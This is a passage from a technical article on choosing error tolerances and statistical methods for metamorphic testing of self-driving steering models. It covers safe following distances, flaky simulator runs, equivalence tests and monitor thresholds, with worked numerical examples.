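The limit on the error depends on the controller as well as the road. If the controller in the example corrects only a quarter of the reported distance at each step, the allowed error falls from 0.65 m to 0.45 m. The limit also depends on how the car's motion is modelled, and the example ignores the direction the car is pointing. A tolerance calculated for one car may therefore be unsafe for another with identical cameras. A network that computes steering directly from the image has no separate perception output, so a contract for it would have to limit the steering angle at each position in the lane.

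### Margins for the car ahead

The lane calculation doesn't cover the gap to other vehicles. One source for that margin is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. Its minimum following distance assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind first accelerates during its reaction time and then brakes more gently:

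d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the reaction time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b₁ is the least braking the rear car is sure to apply, and b₂ is the front car's hardest braking. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

For two cars at 20 m/s, the minimum safe gap is 56.5 m if the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a one-second reaction time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car is set to keep a gap of 65 m, its perception can overestimate the gap by up to 8.5 m before the real gap falls below the minimum. A tester could use this as the largest allowed error in measured distance. If rain cuts both braking figures by a quarter, the minimum rises to about 68 m, and a gap of 65 m is too short even with perfect perception.

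Someone still has to choose the braking and acceleration values, and the result is sensitive to them. But engineers can measure how hard cars brake and argue about the figures, which is harder to do for a tolerance of some round number of degrees.

### From errors to differences

All these methods limit how far an output may be from the correct one, whereas a metamorphic test limits the difference between two outputs. If the correct angle is the same in clear air and fog, as in the earlier example of 4.0 and 4.6 degrees, then by the triangle inequality the model's two errors must add up to at least the difference between its outputs. If E is the largest safe error, a difference of more than 2E proves that at least one output has an unsafe error.

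The tolerance ε has to be narrower for a pass to guarantee that the error in fog stays within the limit E. If the error in clear air is at most e₀ and the two outputs differ by at most ε, the error in fog is at most e₀ + ε, so the tester has to choose ε ≤ E − e₀.

At 72 km/h, the simple formula allows an error of about 0.7 degrees for one second. If the tester knows that the model's error in clear air is at most 0.3 degrees, the difference between the two outputs has the following meaning:

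| Difference between clear air and fog | Error in fog |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.4° | Within the limit |
| 0.4° to 1.0° | Could be within the limit or over it |
| More than 1.0° | Over the limit |

If the two outputs differ by 0.8 degrees, for example, the model may be 0.3 degrees too far left in clear air and 0.5 too far right in fog, which is acceptable. But it may also be 0.3 degrees too far right in clear air and 1.1 too far right in fog, which is not. A band of 0.4 degrees therefore produces false alarms, and a band of 1.0 degrees misses faults. Without a limit on the error in clear air, only a difference of more than 1.4 degrees would be conclusive, and even that wouldn't show which output was wrong. Deng and colleagues' band of 1.39 degrees is almost this wide, so at this speed and duration a violation would be strong evidence of a fault, but a pass would mean little.

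If the correct angle itself changes in fog, the tester has to subtract the size of that change from the lower limit and add it to the upper one.

Fog can affect every frame for minutes, and the errors it causes are likely to point the same way. For an error that lasts ten seconds at 72 km/h, the formula allows less than 0.01 degrees, which no steering network could meet, so the tester has to rely on the model to steer back towards the centre. If the model steers back by 2 degrees for each metre the car is off-centre, a constant error of up to 1.7 degrees leaves the settled car within 0.85 m of the centre. The tester should measure this correction on foggy images taken from off-centre positions, because fog may weaken it. A closed-loop drive through simulated fog tests the error and the correction together, although repeat runs of the same drive can end differently.

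## Tolerances set from statistical tests

A model's steering may differ by half a degree between two runs of the same simulated bend, both in clear air. A test with a tolerance of 0.4 degrees would then report a violation although nothing relevant has changed. Testers therefore need to know how much the output varies between identical runs before they can decide whether a difference between clear air and fog is due to the fog. They can use statistics to measure this variation and to work out how many runs a reliable verdict needs, but not to determine how large a difference is safe.

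### Why repeated runs differ

A trained steering network usually gives the same or nearly the same angle when it processes the same image twice on one computer, but some newer models are random by design. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) tested a robot arm whose model turns random noise into movements, so the same instruction and starting position can lead to different actions. The transformation may also be random, for example if a rain generator places the drops differently each time.

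Simulators add variation of their own. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, list several likely causes:

- Tasks such as physics and rendering run at the same time and may finish in a different order.
- Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits.
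- Some programs schedule tasks by the real clock, so a slow computer may simulate a drive differently from a fast one.
- Many simulators use game engines, whose designers may have put fast graphics ahead of exact repetition.

In closed-loop tests, tiny differences can grow from one image to the next. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that runs in CARLA varied more when there were collisions or the computer was heavily loaded. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) could not fully reproduce many of the failures it found in Baidu's Apollo driving software, mainly because Apollo itself doesn't behave identically each time.

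### How much the results vary

A test is flaky if it can both pass and fail without any change to the program or the test. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran each of their simulated driving tests ten times and counted the tests whose verdict changed. In most setups they checked four requirements, such as staying in the lane and keeping a distance from other vehicles, so the table gives a range.

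| Driving system | Simulator | Tests | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's built-in driver | CARLA | 1,000 | 4% to 16% |
| Pylot, with separate modules | CARLA | 1,000 | 0% to 6% |
| Transfuser, end-to-end | CARLA | 100 | 0% to 40% |
| BeamNG's built-in driver | BeamNG | 1,000 | 22% to 74% |
| The same, lane keeping on an empty road | BeamNG | 1,000 | 1% |

Osikowicz and colleagues ran a fixed end-to-end model ten times on each of 128 CARLA scenarios. In 40 of them (31%), the number of safety violations varied between runs. At one junction, the car sometimes got through safely, sometimes blocked another car and sometimes hit it. In another scenario, the car drove through a barrier every time because of a software bug, but CARLA counted between zero and five collisions. A second simulator, MetaDrive, repeated all 200 of its scenarios exactly.

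*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of its tests that were flaky. Discarding such tests is risky because a car that crashes in one run out of ten may have a real fault. When Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests, only one showed something physically impossible, a road that disappeared from under the car.

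Running each test once can miss such faults. In 1,000 random tests of Pylot, single runs found 19 failures to keep a distance from other vehicles, while running each test ten times and counting the worst result found 66. Even ten runs can miss a fault, since a scenario that goes wrong 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all ten.

A tester can sometimes reduce the variation by shortening the test. Valle and colleagues cut failing tests down to the parts needed to cause the failure, and the shorter versions often reproduced it more reliably. Testers also can't tell from repeated runs in one simulator how much the results depend on that simulator. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping model completed a road in the Udacity simulator but failed on it in two others.

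### A band that allows for noise

Suppose each steering output varies around the same average with a standard deviation of 1 degree, following a bell curve, and fog has no effect. The difference between one clear run and one foggy run then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 degrees. It exceeds 2 degrees in one direction or the other about 16% of the time, so a 2-degree band would flag 16% of identical behaviour. To hold false alarms to 5%, the band has to be

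1.96 × 1.41 = 2.8 degrees

If fog shifted the steering by 1 degree, the difference between a single pair of runs would exceed this band only 11% of the time. Widening the band reduces false alarms but misses more faults, and narrowing it does the opposite, whereas more runs can reduce both errors. If the tester averages ten runs in each condition, the noise in the difference falls to 0.45 degrees and the 5% band to 0.9 degrees, so the test detects the same shift 61% of the time.

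Testers sometimes set a tolerance without first measuring the noise. In the drone simulations of *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, the durations of two flights could differ by at most 3 seconds. After one pair differed by about 7 seconds, apparently because the computer was overloaded, the researchers widened the tolerance to 10 seconds and saw no more violations. They may have been right about the cause, but if testers widen the tolerance after every violation, the test will eventually stop detecting faults.

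### Statistical metamorphic testing

Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing in 2007 for programs with random output. A companion paper, *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests*, deals with the wider problem of judging test results for such programs. Yoo, in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, sets out the procedure, which for a steering model would be as follows:

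1. Choose a source input and make the follow-up input from it.
2. Run the model many times on each.
3. Apply the expected change, if any, to the source outputs.
4. Use a hypothesis test to compare the two sets of outputs, for example by their averages.
5. Report a violation if a difference this large would arise by chance less than, say, 5% of the time.

Yoo tested a program that selects features for the next version of a software product within a budget. The program searches partly at random, so two runs may select different features, but shuffling the list of candidates shouldn't make its selections better or worse on average.

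Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, used the method on networks that detect pneumonia in X-ray images. Training starts from random values, so they trained each network several times and compared the sets of results. They didn't fix the random seed, which determines a program's random choices, partly because training on graphics processors can vary even with a fixed seed. Their relations detected 85.71% of the faults they planted in the code.

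*Testing Scientific Software* (2018) points out that a statistical oracle cannot determine whether a single test case has passed. In a driving test, it can show that fog shifts a model's steering on average, but not which foggy run was wrong.

Comparing averages can also miss large changes. Suppose a model steers 3.5 degrees left of a box in half its runs and 3.5 degrees right in the other half, and fog makes it drive straight at the box every time. The average steering angle is zero with and without fog. A test that compares whole distributions would detect the change easily.

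### Why finding no difference isn't enough

If the hypothesis test finds a difference, that is good evidence against the relation. But the test may find no difference simply because it had too little data. In Yoo's version, the program passes whenever the test finds no difference, and Yoo writes that "it is likely that A is not faulty", where A is the program.

Suppose fog shifts the steering by 1 degree and the differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of 1.4 degrees. With five pairs, a tester who knows this standard deviation would miss the shift about 64% of the time. With a single pair and no other information about the noise, no hypothesis test could detect a shift, so every model would pass. A tester who wants a model to pass therefore has a reason to run as few pairs as possible.

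With too many runs, the test can fail because of differences too small to matter to the car in practice. With 10,000 pairs, for example, even a shift of 0.05 degrees would almost certainly fail the test.

In PeerJ's *Review History*, one reviewer of Rehman and Izurieta's paper raised the risk of missed differences. More broadly, *A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms* reviewed software engineering research from 2009 and 2010 and found that studies of randomised algorithms tended not to account properly for chance.

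### Equivalence testing

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The tester chooses a margin, here 1 degree, and the model passes only if the data show that the average shift is smaller than the margin. The usual method is two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a shift of 1 degree or more to the left, and the other does the same for a shift to the right. If each test has a 5% risk of error, the model passes when the 90% confidence interval for the average shift lies entirely between −1 and 1 degree.

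Suppose the tester measures an average difference of 0.3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.4 degrees between pairs. With 50 pairs, the standard error is 1.4/√50, or 0.20 degrees. Multiplying the standard error by 1.68, the value from Student's t distribution for 50 pairs, gives 0.33, so the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.63 degrees and the model passes. With ten pairs, the interval runs from −0.51 to 1.11 degrees. That interval includes shifts of more than 1 degree, so the result is inconclusive.

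The table compares this with the ordinary test, which passes the model if zero lies inside the 95% interval.

| Pairs of runs | 95% interval | Ordinary test | 90% interval | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.70 to 1.30 | Pass | −0.51 to 1.11 | Inconclusive |
| 50 | −0.10 to 0.70 | Pass | −0.03 to 0.63 | Pass |
| 200 | 0.10 to 0.50 | Fail | 0.14 to 0.46 | Pass |

With more data, the model fails the ordinary test it had passed, even though the measured shift is still only 0.3 degrees. In the equivalence test, more data makes a model with a small true shift more likely to pass. If the true shift is 0.3 degrees, about 26 pairs give the model an 80% chance of passing.

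If the result is inconclusive, the tester needs more runs. The model fails only if the whole interval lies beyond the margin, as it would with 50 pairs and an average difference of 1.8 degrees.

The margin has to be based on something other than statistics, such as the room the car has in its lane. A margin set as a fraction of the noise, such as half a standard deviation, works for any model and any unit, but it would be wider for an erratic model, as under DeepTest's rule.

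### Limits on how often a model may fail

An average can also hide rare failures. If fog makes a model swerve by 10 degrees in one run out of 20 and otherwise has no effect, the average shift is only half a degree, and given enough runs the model passes a test with a 1-degree margin. The tester can prevent this by limiting how often the difference may fall outside the tolerance band, for example to 1% of runs.

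A tester needs 299 independent runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a model violates the tolerance band in less than 1% of runs.

*Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) requires follow-up tests to pass with at least a set probability. It suggests checking this with a Bayes factor or a sequential probability ratio test. The sequential test compares two possible pass rates after every run and stops once the evidence clearly favours one.

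Suppose the two rates are 99% and 95%. Each pass multiplies the odds in favour of 99% by 0.99/0.95, or 1.04, and each failure multiplies them by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the tester stops at odds of 19 to 1, a model that never fails needs 72 runs, and each failure adds about 39 more. A bad model usually fails quickly, which saves a lot of simulation time.

A test that limits the share of video frames in violation should also limit how many violations may occur in a row. At 20 frames a second, a 1% limit allows 12 violations a minute. These hardly matter if they are scattered, but 12 in a row with a 2-degree error in the same direction move a car at 72 km/h about 0.9 m sideways, enough to reach the lane line.

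### Correlated frames and repeated tests

These calculations assume independent runs, and neighbouring video frames are far from independent. If a model steers badly in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, which shows almost the same road. In a simple model where the correlation between neighbouring frames is ρ and fades steadily with distance, n frames contain about as much information about the average as

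n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.95, the 5,614 frames of the Udacity test drive are worth only about 144. A tester who treated them as independent would get a confidence interval about six times too narrow. The simplest remedy is to calculate one result per drive, or per well-separated stretch of road, and count those instead of frames. Repeating a single scene 50 times doesn't help with this, because it only shows how the model behaves in that scene.

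Testing many relations raises the number of false alarms. If a good model undergoes 20 independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate each, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The tester can restore the overall rate to about 5% by allowing each test only 0.25%. In the example with 1 degree of noise, however, the band must then widen from 2.8 to 4.3 degrees.

Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple testing when a model must pass all 20, because a model that violates one of the relations still has at most a 5% chance of passing overall. But a good model can easily fail at least one test. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has only a 1% chance of passing all of them. The tester therefore needs enough runs to make a good model nearly certain to pass each test.

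### Choosing a band from the cost of mistakes

If experts have already judged some pairs of outputs as acceptable or unacceptable, the tester can choose the band that makes the mistakes cheapest. The total cost of a band is

(false alarms × cost of each) + (missed faults × cost of each)

In this hypothetical example, 900 of 1,000 labelled pairs are acceptable and 100 are not. The differences have a mean of zero for acceptable pairs and 4 degrees for unacceptable ones, with a standard deviation of 1.41 degrees in both groups. The last three columns give the total penalty if a missed fault counts 3, 10 or 100 times as much as a false alarm.

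| Band | False alarms | Missed faults | Cost at 3 | Cost at 10 | Cost at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 432 | 2 | 438 | 452 | 632 |
| 2° | 142 | 8 | 166 | 222 | 942 |
| 3° | 31 | 24 | 103 | 271 | 2,431 |
| 4° | 4 | 50 | 154 | 504 | 5,004 |

The best of these bands are 3, 2 and 1 degrees for cost ratios of 3, 10 and 100, respectively. DeepTest uses λ to make the same trade-off, but has no count of missed faults to check it against.

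The best tolerance band depends as much on the mix of pairs as on the weight given to each kind of error. If unacceptable differences are much rarer on the road than among the labelled pairs, the best band is wider than the one in the table. The labels may also be unreliable, since people often disagree about what counts as acceptable driving. The tester should check the chosen band on pairs that were not used to choose it.

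### How MarMot sets its thresholds

MarMot, the monitoring system that Ayerdi and colleagues built, checks while the car is moving whether a difference is large enough for an alarm. Its score is a weighted sum of the last ten differences, with weights of 1 for the most recent, 1/2 for the one before it, 1/3 for the next, and so on. A constant difference gives a score 2.9 times its own size, so the alarm threshold is not on the same scale as the steering.

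Ayerdi and colleagues recorded seven normal laps with their small rover and set the threshold for each relation 10% above the highest score it produced. Ideally, they would have fitted a known probability distribution to the scores from normal driving and chosen a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate, but some of the scores didn't fit any such distribution.

Seven laps are few for setting a threshold. If normal laps vary at random, the next one has a one in eight chance of exceeding the highest of the previous seven, and the added 10% reduces this chance by an unknown amount. None of the relations produced a false alarm on 30 further laps of the same circuit, but that is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10% per lap. In the simulator, false alarms occurred on 0% to 20% of normal stretches, depending on the relation. The threshold also depends on how long the tester records,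 because the highest score can rise but not fall as laps are added.

The mirror relation raised many alarms on laps that mildly damaged networks completed safely, which seems to be due more to the threshold than to the relation itself. On each circuit, every recording in which a damaged network left the track had a higher mirror score than any recording in which a damaged network stayed on it. A higher threshold could therefore have separated the two groups perfectly, but Ayerdi and colleagues would have needed these labelled recordings to find it.

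A higher threshold would probably have made MarMot worse at detecting bad images. When the researchers added noise, blur, fog and similar effects, the mirror relation predicted only 35% of the resulting failures on the first circuit and 65% on the second. They think this is partly because the rover left the track so soon after the image changed. They suggest trying a 20% margin where false alarms are very undesirable, and say choosing thresholds needs more research.

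### Relations that include the model's uncertainty

A model may give the right answer in fog but be close to giving a wrong one. An ordinary invariance test passes a model that steers 4 degrees on both the clear and the foggy image, even if repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off vary by 0.2 degrees on the clear image and by 3 degrees on the foggy one.

Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, added a second condition for such cases. The two outputs must agree within a tolerance, and the model's uncertainty on the changed image must also stay below a limit. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to alter pictures from the Udacity simulator in three ways, and checked whether violations predicted crashes by NVIDIA's DAVE-2 network. They compared the results with those of DeepRoad and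 SelfOracle, a monitor that looks for images unlike the training data.

| Method | Crashes detected | False-alarm rate | Cases without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background changed | 137 of 196 | 16.0% | 480 |
| Snow added | 141 of 196 | 15.0% | 480 |
| Lane narrowed | 135 of 196 | 18.1% | 480 |
| SelfOracle, best version | 108 of 196 | 6.4% | 2,848 |
| DeepRoad | 44 of 196 | 6.4% | 3,901 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that their method also had the highest precision, the share of alarms that were followed by a crash. For the snow relation it was 66%, compared with 37% for SelfOracle. But the comparison isn't fair, because they tested their own method on far fewer cases without a crash, so fewer false alarms were possible. At a 15% false-alarm rate, the snow relation would have raised about 427 false alarms on SelfOracle's 2,848 cases, and its precision would have been about 25%. The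 new relations detect more crashes, but at more than twice SelfOracle's false-alarm rate, and SelfOracle might also have detected more crashes with a lower threshold.

The results also don't show whether the uncertainty condition helped. Zhang and colleagues don't give the limits they used or compare the relations with and without it.

The condition can also make a valid relation invalid, because a good model should become less certain when snow hides part of the road. A tester could instead treat high uncertainty as a reason to run the scene more often, or require the car to slow down when the model's uncertainty rises.
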